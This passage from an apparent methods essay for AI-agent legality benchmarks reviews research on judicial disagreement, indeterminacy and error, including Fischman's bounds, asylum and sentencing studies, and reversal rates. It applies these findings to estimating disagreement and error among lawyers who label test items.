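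Fair warning is the better guide for scoring agents. An agent that acted in 2019 could not have read an opinion published in 2021, and a test that marks it down for following the precedents of the time measures foresight. The later ruling is relevant evidence for judging how well the labellers understood the statute. Test designers can serve both purposes by keeping the original label, with its date and the decisions it was based on, and adding the new one beside it. An item about Perplexity's shopping assistant would already need two labels for 2026, one for March and one for August.

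## Inconsistency, indeterminacy and error

When the Ninth Circuit overturned the trial judge's order against Perplexity, one of the two courts may have misread the computer-access statute, or the statute may have left the point open. We can't tell which from the rulings alone. Disagreement over a large number of cases is more informative, because judges who often differ cannot all be right about questions that have answers. *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) works out how much follows from this, using only the rate at which each judge decides each way and without taking a position on what the law requires.

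Suppose every decision is yes or no, such as granting or refusing asylum. The pairwise inconsistency of two judges is the share of cases they would decide differently if each heard every case separately, with the same evidence and arguments. A whole court's inconsistency is the average over all pairs of judges, which is the probability that two randomly chosen judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently.

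The other two quantities depend on what the law requires. Every case falls into one of three groups, whose shares add up to one:

r + s + u = 1

The law requires a yes in a share r of the cases, a no in a share s, and neither in the remaining share u, which is the indeterminacy rate. A judge's error rate is the share of all cases in which she gives the opposite of the answer the law requires, so no answer in an indeterminate case is an error.

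Dworkin and Hart held rival theories of law, but both could accept these definitions and the equation. Dworkin would put u close to zero, and Hart would put it higher. Error here means a wrong result, so a judge who reaches the right result for a bad reason has not erred. Errors of reasoning are therefore at least as common as errors of result.

Consistent decisions are easily mistaken for correct ones. Fischman imagines a court of two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way, so their inconsistency is zero and their error rate is 100%. If a third judge joins them and decides every case correctly, two of the three possible pairs of judges always disagree. Inconsistency rises to 67%, while the error rate falls to 67%.

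### Judges who never hear the same case

Most trial courts assign each case to a single judge, so nobody sees how another judge would have decided it. If a court assigns cases randomly, each judge receives a similar mixture, and a large gap between the rates at which two judges rule for plaintiffs must come from the judges. But equal rates do not show that two judges agree. Two judges who each rule for plaintiffs half the time might choose the same half or opposite halves, or might both be deciding at random.

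Let p and q be the shares of cases in which two judges say yes, and let x be the share in which both do. The first judge alone says yes in p − x of the cases and the second alone in q − x. Their disagreement d is the sum of the two:

d = p + q − 2x

Court records give p and q but not x. The overlap x cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates, which gives the lowest possible disagreement, p − q or q − p, whichever is positive. At the other extreme, the judges overlap as little as they can. If p and q add up to less than 100%, they need not overlap at all, and if they add up to more, the excess must overlap. So:

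|p − q| ≤ d ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

Fischman tests the formula on two Supreme Court justices, who hear the same cases. In a standard database that codes each vote as liberal or conservative, Clarence Thomas cast liberal votes 29% of the time in the Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62% of the time. Those two rates alone imply that they disagreed in at least 62 − 29 = 33% of cases and at most 62 + 29 = 91%.

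Justices Ginsburg and Thomas voted in opposite directions in 41% of cases. Ginsburg alone cast the liberal vote in 37% of cases and Thomas alone in 4%. They both voted liberal in 25% and both voted conservative in 34%.

The lower bound would have been exact if Thomas had never been the more liberal of the two. Statisticians call such a pair of judges monotonic, meaning that one is at least as ready as the other to say yes in every case. Fischman thinks this is implausible for judges in general, but he expects it to be closer to the truth within a narrow field of law, where judges tend to differ along one dimension.

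Later evidence supports his doubt. The economist Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 cases in which several judges voted on the same defendant, in five settings that included the US Supreme Court, a Norwegian appeal court and one in São Paulo. *Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) reports that in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed, their votes did not follow the usual order from strict to lenient. A judge who is tough on drug offences may be lenient on white-collar crime. Sigstad also found that such reversals largely cancel out when researchers use judges' strictness to estimate the effects of a prison sentence, but they still matter when measuring how often judges disagree.

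Two judges can disagree often and still have similar rates, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. If d is the share of cases on which they disagree, and v is the share of those disagreements that run against their usual order, the gap between their rates is d × (1 − 2v). For Thomas and Ginsburg, v was 4/41, or about 10%, so the gap was about 80% of d. If v were 25%, the gap would be half of d, and if v were 50%, their rates would be identical however often they disagreed.

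It is not yet clear whether these reversals come from mixing different kinds of case or from disagreement about similar ones. *Testing Identifying Assumptions in Examiner IV Designs* (Sigstad, Uhl and Šoltés, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in July, to find out. The plan is to give some Polish prosecutors only written shoplifting cases and others written cases covering a wide range of crimes. If reversals are common even for shoplifting, lower bounds will understate disagreement in narrow fields as well.

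Researchers can tighten the bounds by dividing the cases into groups. Suppose two judges each grant half of the asylum claims they decide, and half of the claims come from country A and half from country B. Based on the overall grant rates alone, the lower bound on their disagreement is zero. But if one judge grants 80% of the claims from A and 20% from B, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree in at least 60% of the cases from each country, and therefore overall. Fischman proves that dividing the cases in this way never makes the bounds wider, although it sometimes leaves them unchanged.

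Other researchers get a single figure by making stronger assumptions. The economist Norris assumes that every case has a strength, which each judge perceives with some error, and that judges approve claims that look stronger than their personal threshold. This model separates a judge's leniency from her unpredictability, but only if judges rank cases on a single scale of strength.

### A court of seven judges

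With more than two judges, the lower bound on a court's inconsistency is the average of the lower bounds for each pair. Fischman gives the example of seven judges who say yes in 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60% of cases. They form 21 pairs, and the differences between their rates add up to 440 percentage points, so inconsistency is at least 440/21, or about 21%. It would be that low only if all seven ranked the cases in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line between yes and no.

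The upper bound is not an average in the same way, because three judges voting yes or no cannot all disagree with one another. Disagreement is greatest when the judges spread their yes votes as evenly as possible over the cases. The seven rates add up to 230%, so the average case receives 2.3 yes votes. An even spread gives two yes votes to 70% of the cases and three to the other 30%. A case with two yes votes and five no votes has 2 × 5 = 10 disagreeing pairs out of 21, and one with three yes votes and four no votes has 3 × 4 = 12. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 pairs out of 21, or 50.5%.

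Fischman argues that an even spread could occur if the parties settle the strongest and weakest cases before trial, leaving only evenly balanced ones. Otherwise it seems implausible, since judges surely agree to some extent about which cases are strong.

The real inconsistency of this court therefore lies between 21% and 50.5%. A range that wide makes it hard to evaluate a reform. If a new guideline moved the range to between 15% and 45%, nobody could tell from the rates whether the judges had become more consistent.

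### From disagreement to error

The same seven rates also limit how often the judges can be right. Suppose first that every case has one right answer, so that u is zero, and that the law requires a yes in exactly 30% of cases. The judge who says yes in 10% of cases must have wrongly said no in at least 20%, and the judge who says yes in 60% must have wrongly said yes in at least 30%. The judge who says yes in 30% might have made no mistakes. The smallest possible error rates for the seven judges are 20, 10, 5, 0, 5, 20 and 30%, an average of 12.9%.

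The correct share is unknown, but any figure other than 30% makes the total larger. At 25% or 35%, for example, the seven minimum error rates add up to 95. This is because 30% is the median of the seven rates, and the sum of distances from a set of numbers is smallest at their median. So if every case has a right answer and each judge hears an equal share of the cases, at least 12.9% of the court's decisions are wrong.

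Suppose instead that no judge ever errs. The judge at 10% and the judge at 60% must disagree in at least half of all cases, and both can be right only where the law permits either result, so at least half of all cases must be indeterminate. The five judges in between do not affect this minimum.

Between these extremes, some cases are open and some decisions are wrong. If the law requires a yes in a share r of cases and leaves a share u open, a judge who never errs says yes in at least r and at most r + u of them. A judge whose rate lies outside that window must have erred at least as often as the distance to its nearer edge. For a window of a given width, the smallest possible error rate for the court comes from sliding the window along until the average distance is as small as possible:

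E(u) = the minimum, over r, of the average of max(r − p, 0) + max(p − r − u, 0)

Here p is each judge's rate of saying yes, and judges with more cases count for more in the average. With 20% of cases open, a window from 20% to 40% is one of the best positions. It contains four of the seven judges, and the other three lie 10, 10 and 20 points outside it, so the average distance across all seven is 40/7, or 5.7 percentage points. Repeating the calculation gives the following figures for the seven-judge court.

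| Share of cases in which the law is open | Smallest possible share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12.9% |
| 10% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0% |

These points form what Fischman calls the indeterminacy-error curve, with indeterminacy on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. The first ten points of indeterminacy remove 4.3 points of necessary error, because widening the window brings it closer to most of the judges. The last ten remove only 1.4, because by then only one judge, at the edge, is still outside the window.

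The judges' rates rule out every combination below the curve but give no reason to prefer one combination above it to another. Anyone who believes legal questions have right answers must accept a point on the vertical axis, at 12.9% or higher. Anyone who follows Holmes in treating law as a prediction of what courts will do rejects the idea of judicial error, and so must accept a point on the horizontal axis, at 50% or higher.

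The error rate also has an upper limit, but it is seldom useful. If every case has a right answer, the seven judges' error rate could be as high as 87.1% (100 minus 12.9). That would require most of the judges to be wrong in every case. Fischman sets this possibility aside for ordinary courts, though he thinks it could arise where the law is out of date or the legal system is unjust.

### Asylum claims in New York

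American immigration judges decide whether asylum applicants have a "well-founded fear of persecution" in their home country. They hear large numbers of similar claims, mostly assigned at random, which makes them a good subject for the method. Fischman studied 2,593 cases decided in 2003 by the New York immigration court, the busiest of 53. All the applicants were Chinese and had applied for asylum on their own initiative, not as a defence against deportation.

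Fischman counted abandoned and withdrawn claims as refusals. Some researchers exclude these claims, but applicants abandon or withdraw claims more often when they are assigned a strict judge, so excluding them would make strict judges look more lenient than they are.

Twenty-seven judges decided at least 50 of the cases each. One granted asylum in 2% of cases and another in 89%, with the rest spread fairly evenly in between, so a few eccentric judges do not explain the range. These rates imply that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a randomly chosen claim between 28.8% and 51.7% of the time. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum to 26.6%.

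Some combinations of error and indeterminacy are then impossible. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly, which is more than 500 claims. If the law left 20% of the claims open, at least 10% of the decisions were still wrong. The judges could all have been free of error only if at least 84% of the claims had no single right answer. (The gap between the highest and lowest grant rates is 87 points. The lower figure probably reflects an allowance for sampling error.)

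These figures come from a conference draft of the article, in which Fischman warned that he had not yet corrected a problem with his method for estimating sampling error. He expected the results to change little, but the published numbers may differ slightly. The main conclusion does not depend on the correction, because a spread from 2% to 89% among judges with 50 or more cases each is far too wide to be due to chance.

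It is less certain how much of the disagreement was about law. An asylum judge has to decide whether to believe the applicant, and some judges are much more sceptical than others. "Error" and "indeterminacy" therefore cover questions of both fact and law here. A labeller who reads an item in a test of AI agents receives the facts in writing, which removes much of this source of disagreement. The claims were also not typical of all asylum claims, because an official had rejected each one before it reached a judge. A panel of lawyers labelling written items will probably disagree less than these judges did, but the New York data cannot be used to estimate how much less.

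### Easy cases and clear errors on appeal

Many judges say that hard cases are rare, perhaps one in ten. Fischman (2020), in *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, adapted the method to test such statements on appeal courts. He kept the trade-off between two unknown rates, but replaced indeterminate cases with hard cases and errors with clear errors. His only assumption about the law is that reasonable judges should not disagree in an easy case, so if they do disagree, either the case was hard or one of them made a clear error.

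He found widespread disagreement in Ninth Circuit asylum appeals, so a large share of those appeals must have been hard, or a large share of the votes must have been clear errors, or both. By contrast, the votes of judges in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court in Washington, on labour and environmental cases were consistent with 90% easy cases and 1% clear errors.

Those votes are consistent with the judges' claim that nine cases in ten are easy, but they do not confirm it. Judges can agree about hard cases as well as easy ones, so the votes would fit equally well with a claim that more of the cases are hard. However, if 10% of cases are hard and two judges each make clear errors in 1% of cases, they can disagree in at most 10 + 1 + 1 = 12% of cases, so a court whose judges differed in 30% of cases would refute the claim.

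Appeal judges also discuss a case before they vote, and Fischman notes in the earlier article that they may feel strong pressure to agree. Some cases on a docket may therefore look easy only because judges agreed out of politeness.

Easy cases in this sense are close to what a test designer would call clear cases, and hard cases are close to contested ones. The 2020 article therefore concerns how often reasonable judges may differ. It is the more useful of the two for choosing test items because it does not depend on whether the law has an answer when they differ. A designer who wants only clear cases needs to know how common contested cases are in a field, and the two appeal courts suggest that this depends heavily on the field.

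### The objection that nobody can measure determinacy

Allen (2015), in *Empirical Doctrine*, argues that no empirical method could measure how far legal doctrine, the rules and precedents that judges cite, determines the results of cases. She accepts that researchers can observe whether judges pay attention to doctrine and measure how predictable judgments are. But a result can be predictable without being required by law. If every judge in a town sided with landlords out of habit, a lawyer could predict the result of each eviction case even if statutes and precedents could support either side.

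To measure determinacy itself, a researcher would need a standard of legal correctness to decide in each case whether the available authorities justify only one result. Allen holds that any standard precise enough to do this would conflict with basic features of the legal institution under study. Expert agreement is an obvious candidate, but it is open to Dworkin's objection that a whole profession can be mistaken.

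She mainly criticizes Frederick Schauer, who repeatedly described the extent of determinacy as an empirical question. She thinks this mistake does practical harm. People accept the enforcement of court judgments partly because they believe that doctrine settles at least some cases, and researchers hoping for a reassuring number are distracted from studying how else legal reasoning affects the people who engage in it.

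Fischman concedes most of this, agreeing that nobody can estimate the rate of indeterminacy or error on its own and that choosing a point above the curve requires assumptions about law that no data can test. His method does not need to identify the right answer in any particular case, so it avoids the standard of correctness that Allen objects to. It assumes only that each case either has a required result or does not.

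The bounds still rule out some combinations of determinacy and error. If the law settled nine in ten of the New York asylum claims, the grant rates imply that more than 10% of the decisions were wrong, so the judges can't have followed the law nearly always. This holds on any theory of law that allows for both determinacy and error, and Allen's argument doesn't exclude findings of this kind.

Her objection is much stronger against anyone who argues from agreement. Suppose the seven judges in the earlier example all said yes in the same 30% of cases. The curve would then lie flat along the bottom of the graph, and every combination of error and indeterminacy would be possible. The law might settle every case and the judges might always follow it. The law might also settle no cases, with the judges agreeing because they share a habit, or it might settle every case the opposite way from the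 judges. Agreement therefore cannot show that either error or indeterminacy is low, although disagreement can show that they are not both low.

Fischman mentions one way round this, which is to assume that a result nearly all judges would reach is correct. This is a version of the view that professional agreement settles the law. It would greatly reduce the upper limit on error, but it would also bring back a standard of correctness based on the opinions of the people under study, so Allen would presumably reject it.

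### What a split panel can establish

Unlike judges in a trial court, the members of a labelling panel all answer the same items, so the designer can measure how often they disagree instead of inferring it from their separate rates. This also gives tighter limits on error. When two people disagree about a question that has an answer, exactly one of them is wrong. Thomas and Ginsburg disagreed in 41% of cases, so if all of those cases had right answers, the two justices' average error rate was at least 20.5%. Their voting rates alone would have shown only that it was at least 16.5%.

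In a hypothetical panel, five lawyers each label 100 items as lawful or unlawful, giving 500 answers. They are unanimous on 60 items, split four to one on 25 and split three to two on 15. If every item has a right answer, at least 55 answers (11%) are wrong. This minimum occurs when the majority is always right, with one wrong answer on each four-to-one item and two on each three-to-two item. If the law gives no right answer on the 15 three-to-two items, the minimum falls to 25 wrong answers (5%). It reaches zero only if the law gives no right answer on any of the 40 items that divided the panel.

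None of this shows what happened on any particular item. A split of three to two might mean that two lawyers made a mistake, that three did, or that the law permits either answer. A larger panel would give a more precise estimate of how opinion in the profession divides, but it would not show which explanation is right, since a profession can divide 60 to 40 for any of the three reasons. Even if the designer knew that exactly 15 items were open, she could not assume that they were the 15 with the closest votes, because lawyers who trained on the same textbook may agree about a question that the law has never settled.

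The limits apply to the lawyers' individual answers, but a test usually keeps only one label per item. If the designer records the majority's view, the splits place no upper or lower limit on the accuracy of the labels. All 100 labels could be correct even though at least 11% of the individual answers were wrong, or most of the labels could be incorrect.

Even very high agreement does not rule out a high error rate. If every website's terms in ScrapeBench have one correct reading, the 97.9% agreement between GPT-5.2 and the human labellers implies that their average error rate is at least about 1%, but it could be much higher.

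A designer can still use the splits to test her own claims. Suppose she reports that every item in the 100-item test has a correct answer and that her lawyers were right 95% of the time. These claims cannot both be true, because if every item has a correct answer, the votes imply an error rate of at least 11%. The lawyers were less accurate than she reported, or some items have no correct answer. The votes cannot show which, so she would need other evidence, such as the lawyers' reasons and the authorities they relied on.

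## How often judges decide the same case differently

Suppose a shop sues over an agent that copied its pages, and two judges decide the case differently. They may disagree about the law, such as whether a link at the bottom of a page creates a contract. They may agree about the law but disagree about the facts, such as whether the user ever opened the terms. Or they may agree about both but disagree about the consequences, with one awarding a dollar in damages and the other ten thousand. In a criminal case, they would disagree about the penalty instead of damages.

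Only disagreement about the law bears directly on a legality label. Each item states the facts, so the labeller doesn't have to decide which witnesses to believe, and she doesn't choose a sentence. She applies rules to the stated facts, and disagreement about how a rule applies counts here as disagreement about the law. Most of the often-cited figures on inconsistent judges concern penalties, and many of the others mix disagreement about the law with disagreement about the facts.

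### One file, many judges

The most direct way to measure disagreement is to give many judges the same case documents. The federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested themselves this way in 1974. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) sent them presentence reports, which probation officers write after a conviction to describe the offence and the offender. Fifty judges took part, including all 43 in active service. They chose sentences for the offenders in about 30 reports in six weeks, roughly half a year's normal load. Twenty of the reports were real, with the names and dates changed, and were chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work.

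Partridge and Eldridge compared the sentences that different judges gave in the same 20 representative cases. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether to send the offender to prison at all. In 12 of those 16, the judges still disagreed after Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five harshest and five mildest sentences from each.

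A single dissenter among more than 40 judges breaks unanimity, so the lack of unanimity in 16 of 20 cases does not mean that judges disagreed 80% of the time. In one case, at most five of 48 judges chose prison. The published table of sentences gives upper and lower limits for the number who chose prison in each case. From these limits, one can calculate that two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about a case between 22% and 32% of the time, on average over the 20 cases. This rate fits Fischman's definition of inconsistency and is the figure to compare with those from other courts.

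Almost all the judges were harsher than their colleagues in some cases and milder in others, which fits Sigstad's later finding that judges often depart from their usual order of severity. Experienced judges disagreed as much as new ones.

Partridge and Eldridge worried that judges take less care when no real person will go to prison, and a few of the sentences the judges submitted were unlawful. To check, they looked only at judges with more than five years' service and at eight familiar kinds of offence, and found that sentences varied about as much. They also thought the experiment understated disagreement, because every judge read the same probation officer's account.

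The study has a more basic limitation for legality labels. Every file began with a conviction, and the law gave the judges wide discretion over the sentence. If one judge chooses prison and another chooses probation, both may be acting lawfully and may agree entirely about what the law says. The same limitation applies to *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, by Anderson, Kling and Stith, which compared judges with similar caseloads. It found that in 1986 and 1987, before federal sentencing guidelines took effect, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months.

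In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs concentrated on one point of law. Judges received different precedents and one of two legally irrelevant descriptions of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher with one description than with the other. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

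A gap that wide also implies disagreement among judges who read about the same defendant, because two rates 45 points apart cannot both be close to 0% or 100%. If the rates were 72.5% and 27.5%, two randomly chosen judges from the same group would disagree 40% of the time. Any other pair of rates 45 points apart would mean more disagreement in one of the groups. But the study tested only one point of law, chosen because it was open to argument, in a field American judges rarely encounter. Spamann and a larger team later repeated the study with 299 judges from seven countries, and again could barely detect an effect of precedent.

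### Inspectors in the same kitchen

Food inspectors, like judges, apply written rules to particular facts. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the health department for Seattle and the surrounding county. Half of the inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague. Each scored the violations separately before the two compared notes. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they had seen identical conditions.

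*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that in 60% of inspections, the two inspectors cited major items of the health code differently, even where they agreed about the risks to food. At least part of their disagreement was therefore about what the code required them to cite, which makes this trial more relevant to labelling than the sentencing studies are.

Disagreement is counted per inspection, however, and an inspector checks many items in each one. If the code had 25 major items and disagreements about them were independent, a disagreement rate of under 4% per item would produce at least one difference in 60% of inspections. A test designer who labels single actions should expect a disagreement rate closer to the one per item. Inspectors also agreed more often about critical violations, those most directly linked to illness.

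Guidance could remove some of the disagreement. The joint visits showed which parts of the code caused it, and the department wrote guidance on those parts. In more than 28,000 solo inspections, inspectors in the trial group recorded 17 to 19% more violations than the others and appeared to vary less among themselves. A disagreement that guidance can remove is weak evidence that the rule had no settled meaning.

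An inspector's citations also don't always reflect how she interprets the code, because she can notice a violation and decide not to record it. After the county began displaying restaurant ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable change in how the restaurants handled food. The trial covered only one department, and other codes may be clearer or vaguer.

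### Judge and jury at the same trial

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided cases that were before a jury. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the study with trials held almost 50 years later and found essentially the same rate of agreement between judges and juries.

*Do Judges and Juries See Cases Differently?*, a post on the website PoliSciData, pools these results with those of a study of hung juries, for a total of 4,185 criminal trials. Juries failed to reach a verdict in 267 of them. In the rest, judge and jury agreed about 79% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45. The disagreements ran mostly one way. Judges would have convicted in 56% of the trials that ended in acquittal, but would have acquitted in only 4% of those that ended in conviction. (Eisenberg's team used data from the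 hung-jury project, so the pooled total may count some trials twice, but Kalven and Zeisel supplied most of it.)

Judge and jury hear the same witnesses, and the judge tells the jury what the law is, so when they disagree, it is most likely about whether the evidence proves guilt. Eisenberg and his colleagues found little sign that legal complexity explained the disagreements. Their data fitted a simpler explanation, that judges need less evidence than juries to convict. Labellers don't have to weigh evidence, so the 21% is a poor guide to how often they will differ.

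The comparison is also between one person and a group of twelve who have discussed the case. The post's author simulated this difference and concluded that it could not explain the whole gap. In the most favourable simulation, a lone juror would convict and a jury acquit in 31% of trials, which the author compares with the 56% above. But the 56% is a share of acquittals, and the real figure is about 18% of all trials with a verdict, so the comparison does not rule out group deliberation as the explanation.

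### Similar cases before different judges

Like Fischman's study, *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decision-makers who receive similar cases by chance, but it covered every level of the American asylum system below the Supreme Court. It analysed about 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges, as well as decisions by the appeal board and the federal appeal courts. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building.

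If those two judges received comparable claims, they must have disagreed about at least 83% of them. But they were the most extreme judges on their court, and an average pair would disagree much less often, as in Fischman's New York data. Ramji-Nogales and her co-authors found that outcomes varied with the judge's gender and previous job, and with the quality of the applicant's lawyer. These correlations cannot show how much of the disagreement was about law.

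Asylum grant rates still varied widely between judges in recent years. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) covers the six years to August 2025 and comes from TRAC, a research group that publishes records on individual judges. Judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Some of that spread may come from timing, because policy changed during the six years and some judges sat for only part of them.

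TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges resigned or lost their jobs in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. There were 735 immigration judges at the end of 2024. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. In June 2026, judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases.

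At that rate, two randomly chosen judges can disagree about at most 11% of claims, even if they never grant the same one. Disagreement must therefore be far lower than it was in New York in 2003. The government had replaced many of the judges and most of the others had become stricter, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that asylum law has become clearer.

### Judges who are equally lenient

Grant rates do not show how often equally lenient judges disagree. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found a way to measure this in the Federal Court of Canada, which reviews refusals of refugee status in two rounds. One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an arguable case. If so, usually a different judge holds a full hearing. The court assigns judges in both rounds roughly at random.

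Suppose two first-round judges each let through 14% of claims, the court's average. Other judges then approve 56% of the claims the first judge let through, but only 37% of those the second let through. The first judge is better at finding claims that the rest of the court considers strong, and Norris calls such a judge more consistent. The 56% and 37% match the second-round success rates for judges near the top and bottom of the court.

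Norris estimated from appeals filed between 1995 and 2012 that two equally lenient first-round judges would disagree about 13.2% of claims. For all pairs of judges, the figure was 23.1%. These judges refuse most claims, which limits how often they can disagree. Even two judges who each let through 14% of claims at random would disagree about only 24% of them, so the real judges were only about halfway between chance and perfect consistency. Of the claims that a judge let through, an equally lenient colleague would have refused 57.6%.

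These estimates assume that one judge's misjudgements are unrelated to another's. Without that assumption, Norris can show only that equally lenient judges disagree about at least 3.6% of claims. The model also assumes that the strength of claims and the size of judges' errors follow particular distributions. In support of the model, Norris surveyed refugee lawyers about the judges and found that the lawyers' opinions matched his measures quite well.

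The Canadian result is more useful here than the American asylum figures because the Canadian judges worked from a written file in the first round, as a labeller does. But under Canadian law, they had to decide whether the original refusal was reasonable, not whether the claimant was a refugee. They could also overturn it for unfair procedure as well as for bad reasoning. Two judges might agree that a refusal was wrong but disagree about whether it was unreasonable.

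Norris also looked for signs that the judges belonged to rival schools of legal thought, which would make some pairs agree unusually often. He found no evidence of such pairs. He infers that most of the disagreement came from misreading individual cases, so the same judge might decide differently on a second reading. Judges became more consistent with experience, especially in their first year, and those in their first five years were less consistent when the court was busy. This looks more like inattention than gaps in the law. A panel of hurried lawyers labelling actions could likewise disagree often about questions they would all answer the same way after a careful reading.

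### Panels of three in Switzerland

Appeal courts usually decide in groups, and many European courts never reveal how each judge voted. *Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Decisions* (Hangartner, Lauderdale and Spirig, 2025) begins with two men from Guinea whose asylum appeals reached the Swiss Federal Administrative Court in 2007. The same three judges heard both appeals. They rejected one when a judge from a centre-right party presided, and sent the other back for reconsideration six weeks later, when a centrist presided. The files showed few obvious differences.

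Hangartner and colleagues analysed 1,739 appeals from a single year. A computer program had assigned the judges by language and workload, so after allowing for the applicant's country of origin, the researchers could treat the assignment as random. They tested several rules for how three judges' opinions become one decision. The best fit was a mixture in which the chair decides alone in about 45% of cases and the majority prevails in the rest.

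They estimate that a different panel would have reached a different result in at least 8.4% of the appeals. Like Fischman's lower bound, this minimum assumes that all the judges would rank the cases in the same order. Judges from the right-wing Swiss People's Party would have granted about 4.8% of comparable appeals and Social Democrats 20.3%, but mixed panels reduced the effect of this difference.

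The judges almost always decided from files without a hearing, so how credible witnesses seemed in person played little part. But each appeal required them to judge conditions in another country as well as answer legal questions.

### Forecasting what a panel will do

The studies of random assignment mostly give minimum rates of disagreement. *Statistical Precedent* (Copus 2020) proposes a method for American appeal courts that can be used to set a maximum. A computer model trained on a court's past decisions predicts how likely the court is to reverse a new case, using features such as the subject, the trial judge and the words of the briefs. Copus calls this prediction a statistical precedent. He considers a case easy if the prediction is close to 0% or 100%, and takes a prediction close to 50% as a sign that existing law does not produce a consensus among the judges.

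If the model gives a case a probability p of reversal, and its predictions are accurate on average, two independently chosen panels would be expected to disagree at most this often:

d ≤ 2p(1 − p)

If a model predicts a 50% chance of reversal, two panels would disagree at most 50% of the time. The limit is 18% for a prediction of 90%, and about 4% for 98%. The true rate may be much lower because the model's data may omit a fact that every judge would notice. Suppose a court reverses whenever the notice of appeal was on time and never when it was late. Without the dates, a model might predict 50% for every case, although no two panels would ever disagree.

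A prediction near 50% is therefore a reason to ask lawyers about a case, but it doesn't prove that they will disagree. Copus similarly wants courts to use the predictions to decide which cases need more of the judges' time and which rulings their colleagues should review. He notes that federal appeals courts heard oral argument in fewer than 20% of their cases in 2017, so some inconsistency between panels probably comes from haste.

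### Choosing a range for a test

The table gives plausible rates at which two decision-makers would disagree. The ranges are rounded judgements based on the studies above and do not allow for every kind of error.

| Type of question | Plausible disagreement | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty: prison or not, after conviction | 20–35% | Partridge and Eldridge |
| Fact: whether the evidence proves guilt | About 20% | Judges compared with juries |
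| Fact and law together, with live testimony | 25–50% | Fischman's New York asylum cases |
| Fact and law together, from a written file | 8–25% | Norris; Hangartner and colleagues |
| Law applied to agreed facts, on a point chosen as arguable | 40–50% | Spamann and Klöhn |
| Law applied to agreed facts, for a single item of a detailed code | Perhaps 2–10% | Ho's inspectors, converted from whole inspections |

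The last two rows are the closest to legality labels, but they have the weakest support. One relies on 32 judges and a single legal issue, and the other on food inspectors and an assumed number of items in the code. Their rates also differ widely, because the rate depends mainly on which questions the researcher asks.

The designer of a test largely determines the disagreement rate by choosing the items. Suppose lawyers differ on 2% of clear items and 45% of contested ones. In a test with 80 clear items and 20 contested ones, two lawyers would disagree about 11% of the labels. With 20 clear items and 80 contested ones, the same lawyers applying the same law would disagree about 36%. Court figures have the same problem, since people who litigate are not a random sample of people with legal questions.

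The disagreement rate also depends on how evenly the answers are split. The Canadian judges' 13.2% disagreement rate came from a court that turned away 86% of claims in the first round. In a test where half of the actions are unlawful, two labellers answering at random would disagree 50% of the time. If they were as consistent as the judges, about halfway between chance and perfect consistency, they would disagree about 25% of the time. Using the 13.2% figure for such a test would therefore assume that the lawyers labelling it were almost twice as consistent as the judges.

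## What reversals and dissents show about correctness

A test designer can get legality labels without paying a panel of lawyers by taking the facts of decided cases and recording whether the court found the conduct lawful. The reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a higher court overturns, does not measure how many of these labels are wrong. In 2025 it was about 8% in the US federal courts of appeals and about 75% in the Supreme Court, and most of that gap has little to do with how well the lower judges did their work.

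### Reversal rates in three court systems

In the year to September 2025, the federal courts of appeals decided about 21,700 appeals and reversed 7.9% of them, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*. In the term that ended in summer 2025, the Supreme Court reviewed 59 lower-court decisions with full opinions, according to *The Statistics* (2025), an annual tally in the *Harvard Law Review*. It reversed 31, vacated 13 (cancelling the decision, usually so that the lower court can decide again) and affirmed 15. It reversed or vacated 74.6% in total, close to the average of 71.4% since 2007 reported in Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*.

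The Federal Court of Canada's reversal rate in refugee cases is low or high depending on which refusals are counted. In the two-round review that Norris studied, only 14% of claims passed the first round, so the court overturned around half of the refusals it heard in full but only roughly 5–8% of all the refusals that claimants challenged.

| Court and type of case | Share overturned |
|---|---|
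| US courts of appeals, all appeals | 7.9% |
| US courts of appeals, civil suits without the federal government | 11.5% |
| US courts of appeals, criminal cases | 7.5% |
| Federal Court of Canada, all challenged refugee refusals | 5–8% |
| Federal Court of Canada, refusals heard in full | 37–56% |
| US Supreme Court, full opinions | 74.6% |

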